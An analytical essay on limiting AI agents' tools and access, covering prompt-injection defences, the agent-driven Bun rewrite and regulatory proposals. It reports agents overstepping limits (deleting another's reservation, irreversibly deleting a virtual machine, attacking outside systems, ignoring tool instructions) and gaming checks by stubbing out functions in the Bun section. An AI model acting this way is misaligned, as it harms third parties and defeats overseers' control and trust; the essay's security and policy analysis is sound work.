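An airline's support agent has a known job, but a personal assistant's only fixed purpose is to do what its user asks. That is too broad for a useful list of permissions, and awkward for laws that limit a system to its stated purpose. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money, which the assistant needs to refund last week's payment but should not use when summarizing an inbox. A permanent rule must either allow the tool, which exposes the user to theft during the inbox summary, or forbid it, which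 makes refunds impossible.

The Sapien system writes new permissions for every request. Before the agent starts, a language model reads only the request and the tool descriptions, so hostile text cannot influence it. The model writes a policy stating which calls the agent may make, in what order and with what arguments, and ordinary code enforces it. If the request is to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, the policy might require the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then allow one payment to Acme for an amount on the list. When a request depends on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. This relies on nobody else being able to edit the list.

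The researchers, who work at Google, tested Sapien on 97 short office and travel tasks from AgentDojo and 108 longer ones from a benchmark called Toolathlon. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. For each of the attacker's possible goals, they checked whether any series of calls allowed by the policy would achieve it. They compared Sapien with having no policy and with a plain list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each request.

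| | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, short tasks | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, long tasks | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time, short tasks | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time, long tasks | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four models, and the figures for long tasks are for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full set. With Sapien, agents finished only one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than with no policy, and their success rate on the long tasks was within 4% of the original. Some failures occurred because the policies were too literal. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury".

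An attacker who understood the system would pick from the 7% of attacks that weren't ruled out, so the share of attackers who fail could be lower than 93%. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, which ordinary code can't judge. Usually the harm was in something the agent was supposed to produce. On one task, the agent had to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker's goal was to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The policy can specify which file the agent writes to, but code can't tell whether what the agent writes there is true.

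The long tasks are a better guide to agents with broad access, because the attackers targeted tools the task required. More than a third of those attacks were still possible. The researchers had also removed a tool for running Python code from every agent and made Sapien restrict the commands an agent could run. They acknowledge that a policy can easily constrain a tool that takes a recipient and an amount, but can't do the same for one that runs any program.

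### Whether narrow tools make agents less useful

Few companies would accept narrow tools if they made agents much worse at their jobs. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared browsing with narrow tools in a simulated software company that had its own chat, file-sharing, project-planning and code-hosting services. One agent used a text-based browser. A second had no browser but could search a collection of more than 18,000 narrow tools, such as one that merges a code change. A third received only the few tools that each task required. All three attempted the same 175 tasks, and half of each score depended on finishing the task completely.

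| Model | Browser | Searches for tools | Receives the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 |

Searching for tools raised the score by 5.4 points on average and roughly halved the cost, mostly because the agent no longer had to process whole web pages. GPT-5-mini, however, scored slightly lower than it had with the browser, though it cost less to run. Its searches found only about a third of the tools it needed. When it had the right tools, it scored 16 points higher than with the browser.

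This is encouraging for scoped agents, because their designers choose the tools, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The last column probably makes these agents look a little better than they are, since the researchers picked the tools for each task separately. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may be much better with a browser.

The experiment measured usefulness, not safety. All the agents kept a command line, a Python interpreter and a tool for fetching web pages, so none was scoped in the airline's sense. On a separate set of tasks in Microsoft's cloud service, GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine. The researchers had told the agents to use the narrow tools for those tasks, but GPT-4.1 and o3 often used the command line anyway, so telling an agent to avoid a tool is evidently much less reliable than removing it.

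### What developers give their agents

Most of the tools that developers publish for agents are narrow, but the general ones are far more popular. Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for *How are AI agents used?*. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a language model to classify a tool as general if it gave access to an unconstrained environment, as a browser does, and as narrow if it worked with a constrained one, such as a single company's ticket search.

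General tools made up 14% of the collection but 45% of downloads, and their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the 16 months. The share of tools that make changes, rather than only read or analyse, rose faster, from 27% to 65%. These trends are connected, because 94% of general-tool downloads were of tools that could make changes. The actions that are hardest to check are therefore becoming more common.

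These numbers are uncertain. Downloads don't show how agents used the tools, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the MCP servers (the packages that contain the tools) to download counts. Human experts agreed with the model's general-or-narrow label 72% of the time, so the rise from 41% to 50% may not be exact. Software work accounted for about 90% of downloads, so the figures are best read as a record of what software developers try out. The data also exclude privately built tools, such as the refund tool a real airline would build for itself.

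Businesses may be more cautious. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

A narrow tool can also do a lot of damage. For example, if a tool only transfers cryptocurrency, a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. The number of published MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But Stein considers such narrow tools easier to govern than a browser, because their purpose is obvious.

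### Who writes the list

Someone must foresee what a scoped agent will need, which is easier for some agents than for others. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Only five, all for agents with one kind of job, stated verifiable rules for the agent, such as "no refund once the passenger has flown". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did. Most of the 80 stated no rules, so the agent had to use common sense.

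Vincent argues that "you cannot block what you cannot enumerate". He mentions a reported case in which an agent couldn't find a free table at a restaurant, so it broke into the booking system and deleted someone else's reservation. Hardly anyone would have thought to forbid that. A list of permitted actions avoids the problem because it rules out everything else, including actions nobody thought of. An agent whose only tool books available tables can't delete a reservation.

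These limits also prevent the agent from doing harmless things that its designer didn't think of. For example, a passenger whose cancelled connection has left her wheelchair in another city needs help that isn't on the airline's list of permitted actions, so the agent has to pass her to staff. The airline will probably be happy with its agent if that happens in 5% of conversations, but if it happens in half of them, someone will suggest giving the agent a more general tool, such as a browser.

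Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, think that agents shouldn't rely only on fixed access controls, but should also anticipate how a plan could fail and change it accordingly. This would help with decisions that code can't check, such as whether to tell the passenger that her wheelchair is on its way. It doesn't justify letting a model decide whether a refund exceeds €200, which code can check. Their proposal keeps some outside checks, including validation of tool calls while the agent runs, so they disagree with Hong and colleagues less than it may seem.

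### How a scope grows

Developers tend to add tools to scoped agents over time. Suppose the airline's customers keep asking about visas, and a developer adds a tool that fetches any web page. The agent could already see private bookings and already read untrusted text, such as the hotel bill. The new tool also lets it send data out in a web address, which completes Willison's combination. A tool that fetches pages only from a fixed list of government sites would have been almost as useful and much safer.

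Developers therefore have to review each new tool in combination with all the others. Five tools make 10 pairs, but 50 make 1,225, and some problems only appear when an agent uses three tools together. Developers also have to consider what a tool's arguments can refer to, since even a short web address can lead anywhere, as Anthropic's models showed with their shortened links.

Separate agents can add up in the same way. One agent might read customers' emails, another might search their bookings and a third might send replies. Each looks safe alone, but if the first can write freely to the second, and the second to the third, hostile text in an email can make the second look up bookings and the third send them out. This is a risk for any collection of bounded services like Drexler's. A company can reduce it by having each agent treat messages from the others as untrusted, and by restricting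 those messages to fixed fields such as a flight number and a date. The agent in *TheMCPCompany* is an extreme case of narrow abilities adding up. It had over 18,000 tools that each did one thing, but together they covered almost everything that an employee of the simulated company could do, so it was effectively a general-purpose agent.

### Asking the user

When a company can't decide in advance whether to allow an action, it can have the agent ask the user for approval. Users soon tire of this and approve requests without reading them. Stein expects reviews to become hard work as general tools spread, because the same browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware.

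Sapien's designers avoided the problem by sending each rejection to the agent instead of the user. On the long tasks, the policy rejected about two calls per task, and the agent found an acceptable alternative on the first retry in 84% of cases. If those calls had gone to the user, most of the interruptions would have been unnecessary. Coding agents are also moving away from constant approvals. Willison notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode", which requires fewer approvals, the default for its coding agent on several plans.

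Scoping makes it easier for customers to take the remaining approval requests seriously. The airline's code can fill in a fixed sentence, such as "Cancel your flight to Lisbon on Friday?", and show it only for actions that are hard to undo. The code should write that sentence because a model that an attacker has fooled might describe the action wrongly. An agent with a browser can only ask for permission to click "Continue", and the customer would have to study the page to notice that the click also buys travel insurance.

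## The case for broad autonomy and the rewriting of Bun

Some jobs involve too many steps for a person to approve each one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer in charge. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. He wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

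Sumner isn't a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work. But Bun's code is public, and other programmers have been checking his claims.

### Dividing and checking the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. None of the new code worked at first, so the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands running and worked through the failing tests.

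About 50 workflows organised the work, each a loop that gave tasks to agents, sent the results for review and applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the fixes. The reviewers saw the change but not its author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one change that the compiler had accepted, they caught code that passed a piece of memory to another library to close later but also released it immediately.

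The other main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on each platform for which Sumner gives figures. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work on both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms.

He read a lot of the code, but he can't have read it all carefully. The change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read at 500 lines an hour. So he mostly supervised the process. He read the agents' output to see whether the reviewers were catching real errors, and when something went wrong he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

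Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that this figure doesn't seem to include the cost of the computers that ran the tests.

### What went wrong

About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes, and another ran one that discards them. The agents were undoing each other's work. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands.

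Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the problem stopped within a few hours. This was a small version of what happened in OpenAI's and Anthropic's training exercises, where agents satisfied the stated test without doing the job. During the Bun rewrite, someone was watching, and the remaining tests would have exposed the empty functions anyway.

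Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner writes that a polite request was not enough to isolate these tests, so he had the operating system limit the memory and processing power they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. One came from a check that also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added, and automatic page reloading broke for some projects. The fault didn't appear in the developers' test version, which kept the check. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays a complaint that the developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that he skipped or deleted no tests, which doesn't settle whether he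 altered any.

Finishing the release took much longer than the translation. Lockwood found on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a finished release. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists several promised dates that passed between early July and mid-August. People could install a preview, though, and Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version inside its coding agent, Claude Code, since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and hardly anyone noticed the change.

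The new version also fixes 128 bugs in Bun's last Zig-based release. Some of the credit belongs to Rust and to better tools for finding leaks. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputes how much of the blame belongs to Zig, which he created, and says Bun's main problem was the quality of its code.

### Long autonomy inside one project

The agents worked on one rented machine, in four copies of the project. They could edit files, save and upload their changes, and run the compiler and the tests. A separate set of machines tested the results on each platform. Sumner describes no task that required the agents to log in to a stranger's website, send an email or spend money.

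The rewrite is therefore good evidence for letting agents work autonomously for long periods, but weak evidence for giving them broad access. The agents made thousands of changes that nobody approved one by one, but almost every mistake stayed inside a project they could restore to an earlier version. The rewrite also isn't strong evidence for using a general-purpose model, because a model trained only for programming could probably have done the job.

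Sumner doesn't say, however, whether the machine could reach the rest of the internet. If it could, the agents may have had much more access than the job required. Millions of people also run Bun, so a flaw in the new code could have harmed them even if no agent had ever opened a web page. Their protection was the testing and Sumner's control over when to merge.

The Bun rewrite was also unusually well suited to an agent, because the old program defined the correct behaviour in nearly every case and the tests could detect most departures from it. An agent designing a new product has no existing program or tests to check its work against.

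OpenAI and Anthropic offer general agents for both long projects like this and everyday errands. A developer can give OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code a large programming task and get back a finished proposal. Sumner concludes that "one engineer can do a lot more today than a year ago". For errands, OpenAI's dots work across thousands of apps on their users' behalf. Because projects like Bun mainly need autonomy while errands mainly need access, success at one is a poor argument for granting the permissions the other requires.

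### Work that nobody can plan in advance

People who favour broad autonomy argue that the steps of real work can't be listed beforehand. Tiffany and colleagues made this objection to fixed plans, and Su and colleagues want agents that can revise their plans.

In the Bun rewrite, for example, no one could have listed the 16,000 compiler errors in advance. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts, and before the rewrite he had tried to remove places where two parts depended on each other, but too many remained. Agents had to work out where the interdependent code belonged and move it, and the errors appeared only after that.

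But the agents dealt with all of them using the same few tools, which let them read and edit files, compile the program and run tests. A company can list what an agent may do without knowing in what order the agent will do it. The argument therefore supports using a model general enough to handle surprises and giving it more autonomy, but not necessarily more access.

A surprise that falls outside the job's usual boundaries is a reason to give an agent more access. An airline passenger with a missing wheelchair, for example, needs someone to contact another airport. The company could give its support agent a browser permanently, or have the agent ask for one specific extra permission when such a case comes up. Asking is slower, but it limits the risk to the few conversations that need the extra permission.

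### What gets lost between narrow systems

Another argument is that information is lost whenever one system passes work to the next. This is a familiar problem in human teams. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the economist Mert Demirer advises making software teams smaller now that AI has made each developer more productive, because small teams have fewer communication problems. The three services that might book a flight to Lisbon could have a similar problem. If the first passes on only a date, a route and a price limit, the others won't learn that the traveller is bringing a cello.

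One of Bun's regressions began when an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder for a number that determined how many long file names the program could store. The agent commented that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The limit fell from 8.4 million file names to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded it.

The agents on both sides of that handover were copies of the same general model, but that didn't prevent the loss, because each copy had only the information in its own context. An agent that could keep the whole job in its context for longer would help, as would a better way of tracking unfinished work. A program that searched for stand-ins before each release might have been enough.

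Losing information can also be useful. Sumner deliberately kept the coding agent's reasoning from the reviewers because he thought that agent would be biased towards getting its code accepted. Fixed fields between services also keep out hostile text, though they leave out the information about the cello unless the designer adds a field for luggage.

Taken to its conclusion, this argument supports more generality and more access, with one agent that reads everything, remembers everything and acts on all of it. Willison warns against this combination. The gain may justify the risk in a closed programming project, but when an agent reads email from strangers, losing a few details is probably better than taking that risk.

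### People as the bottleneck

Branwen argued that people become the slowest part of the work as machines speed up. A good deal of evidence from software now supports this.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted output per engineer to double within a year, with the help of AI. Output was measured in pull requests, bundles of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before merging. The target didn't require anyone to use the AI tools, and 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never did.

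Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but AI accounted for only part of the rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard the company as close to an ideal case, because it set no limit on spending for AI tools.

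The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target simply by cutting their work into smaller pieces. But the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
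| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Code review is under similar strain in public projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that a person had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests about eight percentage points less often than others. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may explain much of it.

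Open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days in July, according to Lockwood. Some may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, but somebody has to check which ones are. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude".

All this supports more autonomy but not more access, since the obvious remedy is to let more work through without a person's approval. Automated checks can replace much human review when a mistake is easy to find and undo. The software company could reverse a bad change the next morning, but it couldn't take back an email to its customers. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. That seems right, and it would let a company save its reviewers' attention for the changes that could do the most damage.

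### More code, but not many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and compared how much their activity changed. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 36%. Agents that work while a developer watches added another 109%, and agents that work alone added 34%, for a combined increase of about 180%.

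Yet the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the amount of code by $A$ and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage's output is multiplied by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

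Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it gets 1% more code. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can make up for missing human effort. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho = -3$.

If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code wouldn't raise it noticeably more. Faster coding therefore soon adds almost nothing unless the human stages also speed up.

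Supporters of autonomy can reasonably take this as a reason to automate those stages too, but those stages include deciding whether a product is good enough and whether anyone wants it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. If they were poor, an agent that released software without asking would mostly add more poor apps.

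The 180% figure is also weaker evidence about unsupervised agents than it seems, because most of the growth in commits came from agents that a developer was watching. Unsupervised agents did better on pull requests, adding 72%, but the researchers couldn't measure their effect on releases. The researchers also note that AI tends to write longer code, which would inflate the number of lines.

Company earnings show even less change. *Impacto financiero de la IA* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that 80% of the 1,719 respondents to a McKinsey survey thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw any positive effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, almost the same share as in 2025. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports from the same survey that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was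 expanding its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

That 37% is the share of organisations that benefit, so it would miss any growth in gains at those that already had some. Respondents also judged the benefits themselves, and they answered in May and June, too early to reflect agents that arrived later in the summer. Diario TI also mentions a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 89% of firms reported no effect on labour productivity over a three-year period that mostly predates capable agents.

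AI agents clearly help people produce more code and probably help them finish somewhat more software. None of these studies compared agents with broad access against agents with limited tools, so none shows that the gains depend on broad access. The closest evidence is the test in a simulated software company, where most models did better with narrow tools than with a browser.

### Defenders and attackers

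Attackers won't restrict their agents, so defenders may need agents that are just as capable. OpenAI acted on this idea by having its best hacking models attack its own offline training environment. A weaker or more cautious model might have missed the flaws these models found.

Bun's developers do something similar on a smaller scale. Claude has carried out 11 rounds of security review since the merge. A separate program, called a fuzzer, runs day and night, feeding strange inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. When it finds a bug, Claude reproduces it and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. By July, 100 billion fuzzer runs had led to about 15 pull requests.

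The argument is strong on skill and fairly strong on autonomy, because an attack can spread within hours, as the one on Hugging Face did, while staff are asleep. But defenders need access only to the systems they protect. They can give an agent the source code, a closed copy of the network, and permission to break things, so it doesn't need access to the open internet.

That leaves live emergencies, in which an agent may have to shut down accounts or disconnect servers on a working system. It could disconnect a hospital's records by mistake, or an attacker could trick it into doing so. A company could let the agent isolate a machine immediately, since that is easy to reverse, but require a person's approval before it deletes anything.

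### The cost of holding back

Companies also fear that a rival with fewer restrictions will beat them. He and his colleagues describe how managers already press employees to use AI. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted the tools. A manager who thinks this way may believe that limiting agents would delay the company but not its competitors.

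This fear can be an argument for more generality, autonomy or access, depending on which makes money. So far the case is strongest for autonomy in software. A company that makes its agents stop after every edit would probably fall behind one that relies on good tests. It is much less clear that a company loses by keeping its agents out of bank accounts and away from unfamiliar websites. When Hong and colleagues blocked forbidden actions with ordinary code, their agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

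A restriction that mainly protects outsiders is harder for one company to keep. As with cutting training off from the internet, the careful company bears the burden and outsiders get much of the benefit. If a rival offers a faster agent that submits forms without review, customers have little reason to stay with the careful company, unless the law requires both companies to hold forms for review.

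## The call to recall open-ended agents and what EU law allows

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, wants open-ended agents taken off the market until someone can fix them. A law that made every company hold forms for review would still leave the agents on sale. On 10 October 2026, the day after Anthropic described how its models had misbehaved on live websites, Marcus called on the Trump administration to impose a temporary recall. He already thought OpenAI was handling such incidents badly, and seeing them at Anthropic too convinced him that nobody could trust the current generation of agents. He compared the administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for a monthly report on their crimes.

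The European Union already has a power to recall AI models, though it only partly fits what Marcus wants.

### What a recall would need

Marcus has asked for less at other times. In a PBS interview, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he proposed evolving industry standards, like the best practices that financial firms must follow. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) asked the companies to withdraw internet-connected agents voluntarily and called for the federal government to step in if they refused. He also called for independent scientists to review models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

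In that essay, from 24 November, Marcus adds that no company should release a model without internal consensus that it is safe. He is responding to an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their unreleased models have become too powerful to release safely. Consensus is hard to reach in a company with thousands of staff, and Marcus doesn't say how many dissenters it would take to block a release.

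His comparison with defective brakes works well in some respects. Regulators don't wait for every defective car to crash, and a driver can't accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians, just as an agent's owner can't consent for the people who receive its forms. An agent would also be easier to recall than a car, because the company that hosts the agent can switch it off for everyone in a day and switch it back on later.

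But a brake recall ends when the maker replaces a known part and someone measures the stopping distance. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent test for agents. Marcus would end the recall once companies have "adequate safety solutions", a phrase he and the companies would surely interpret differently. Without a stated failure rate to meet, a temporary recall could last for years, or end as soon as political pressure eased.

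A recall would also take useful help away from customers. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes Meta's Muse as the number one app in the App Store in October. One of the writer's agents found a wrong project number in an email he had sent to his town about a permit, and drafted a correction. Muse found that his airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. Neither task sounds dangerous, but both required access to his private data, and the second required contact with an outside party.

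Marcus had earlier contrasted general models with specialised ones in a *New York Times* essay, and *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* reproduces the passage. He mentions studies in which language models deceived people or tried blackmail, and says AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower. He is right about blackmail, since AlphaFold has no means of attempting it, but his two examples are safe for different reasons. AlphaFold gives an answer that a scientist then uses, so it is close to tool AI. Waymo's car acts without asking anyone and could kill a pedestrian, but the risk is manageable because Waymo can test the same job repeatedly and count the crashes. A company can't test an agent this way if customers can ask it for anything, whatever model it runs on.

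### Narrow applications and smaller swarms

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, also compares AI to a car without working brakes, but he blames the way companies train it. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times), he points out that companies use reinforcement learning to train one model for coding, legal work, advanced mathematics and more, readjusting the same weights each time. Each round may improve the model's score on one metric while disturbing its behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence", and concedes that nobody can be sure it is happening because the models are opaque.

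He proposes simpler metrics, which are harder to game, and applications that each serve a single field and have carefully chosen metrics. He says he doesn't want to put AI models "on cinder blocks". Each field could in principle have its own model, but he thinks it's more realistic for each application to use only some of a general model's abilities.

That concession weakens the proposal, because if a legal application and a coding application run on the same weights, any changes the coding exercises made to those weights are still present when a lawyer uses the legal one. Only separate models, or separately tuned copies, would keep one field's training from affecting another. A narrow application would still limit the damage, as the airline's tools do, but it wouldn't remove the distortion.

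A narrow model can also learn to cheat. OpenAI rewarded an agent in training for copying software that it was supposed to recreate, and a model trained only for programming could have learned to do the same. A model used only for legal work could still harm a client by inventing a precedent, although Acemoglu argues that it shouldn't create broader problems when it optimizes for its metrics. The incidents support his criticism of metrics better than his case for limiting each model to one field.

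Tom Davenport would ban large swarms of agents. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which may be harmless, such as coordinating hospital admissions. A ban has to set a maximum number of agents. The Bun rewrite used 64 copies of Claude at once, and about 1,200 agents used the message board before the break-in at Hugging Face. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. A limit of 100 would allow the Bun rewrite but forbid the work on the mathematical problem, which did no known harm.

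A ban on designing swarms would not have covered OpenAI's hacking test, which put each agent in its own container. A ban on running thousands of agents at once would cover the test, but it would also shut down every popular assistant. A swarm ban also would not address an agent that misbehaves alone, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the Philadelphia police site. A rule could instead require companies to close unapproved routes to the internet and unapproved channels between agents, however many agents they run.

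### Three agents under the three proposals

Marcus doesn't define "open-ended". The table is based on the assumptions that the term describes an agent whose user can ask for anything, and that Acemoglu's proposal would become a legal requirement. Acemoglu doesn't say he wants it to become one.

| Agent | Marcus's recall | Acemoglu's separate fields | A ban on large swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser assistant with access to the user's accounts | Off the market | Only as several products, such as one for travel and one for email | Allowed if it works alone |
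| Coding agent with a command line | Off the market if it can reach the internet | Allowed | Allowed up to the limit |
| Airline support agent with five tools | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The coding agent is the hardest to classify. A programmer could keep it on a machine with no connection, but most projects depend on outside software packages, so she would probably give it a store of approved ones. OpenAI's agents also had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through such a store. A recall would therefore need a definition of internet access that covers indirect routes, or at least a test of whether an agent can get past the controls on those routes.

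The airline's agent could also change category unnoticed if a developer gave it the page-fetching tool to answer questions about visas. Whether it had become open-ended would be debatable, since its job would still be to help with bookings, and regulators would see many such cases.

Some website owners have already begun blocking agents. Maynard reports in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* that Amazon blocked Muse from its store on 20 September, saying that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, and three other financial companies imposed similar restrictions within the same week. Some companies let an agent read an account but not act on it. These blocks protect the companies that have the means to impose them, but some agents can still get past them. OpenAI tells customers that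 if a website blocks a dot's cloud browser, they can ask the dot to try using their own computer instead.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Opponents of such restrictions have long argued that the law should apply to what people do with AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued against proposals to license the development of the most powerful models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose makers can't prevent all misuse, and described a model as a mathematical function that does nothing until someone connects it to something. He concluded that governments should regulate risky applications and hold liable the people who misuse a tool, not the people who made it.

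In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems while the company was still training and testing them. This conflicts with part of Howard's argument, that developing a model can't be a harmful activity because a model can't cause harm without being used. The principle could still hold if testing a model with tools counts as using it, but then a law on uses has to apply inside the laboratory, well before the model has customers.

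Liability is also harder to assign than it was for pens. A traveller who asks her agent for a flight to Lisbon hasn't chosen to exploit a flaw in an airline's server, and may never learn that the agent did so. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026) argues that AI agents are sophisticated instruments without goals of their own, so responsibility belongs to whoever defines their goals and operating parameters. In this case, the traveller set the goal, but the company trained the model and chose its tools and safeguards. If the harm came from a step she never asked for, the company is the better candidate for liability, since only the company could have prevented it.

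Howard's essay is less opposed to Marcus's demand than it first appears. It recommends requiring anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and requiring safety checks before some kinds of connection. Marcus also objects to a kind of connection, and would leave the same models on sale as chat assistants. They differ mainly on how much counts as sensitive. Howard's example is a chemical laboratory, while Marcus would include nearly every website.

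Maynard, who works for the internet security company Akamai, defends a current version of regulation by use. He thinks a website should judge automated visitors by what they are trying to do and how much it can verify about them. It might let any agent browse a catalogue but examine every attempt to pay. Akamai would profit from selling such checks, but the approach is sensible and resembles the airline's checks on refunds. Its weakness is that it relies on websites to do the checking, because a large bank can examine each attempt but a small police department may have only a spam filter.

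### Whether restrictions concentrate power

Howard worried more about power. If the law lets the public use only a restricted service, the staff of a few companies still have the full model. Everyone who wants to compete with them, or to do harm, then has a reason to steal a copy or get a job there. In *Plural AI*, Ramez Naam (2026), a technologist and investor born in Egypt under a dictatorship, makes a similar case against tight control. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI. He compares AI to the printing press and recalls a papal bull of 1501, in which the pope warned that printing could spread serious evils and claimed full control of the presses.

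Naam wants many competing companies and freely available models, so that people defending their own systems have good tools. He also wants companies to use one another's AIs to check their own. METR's inquiry into the July attack shows why this might help, since METR relied heavily on one of the two models involved to read the transcripts. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

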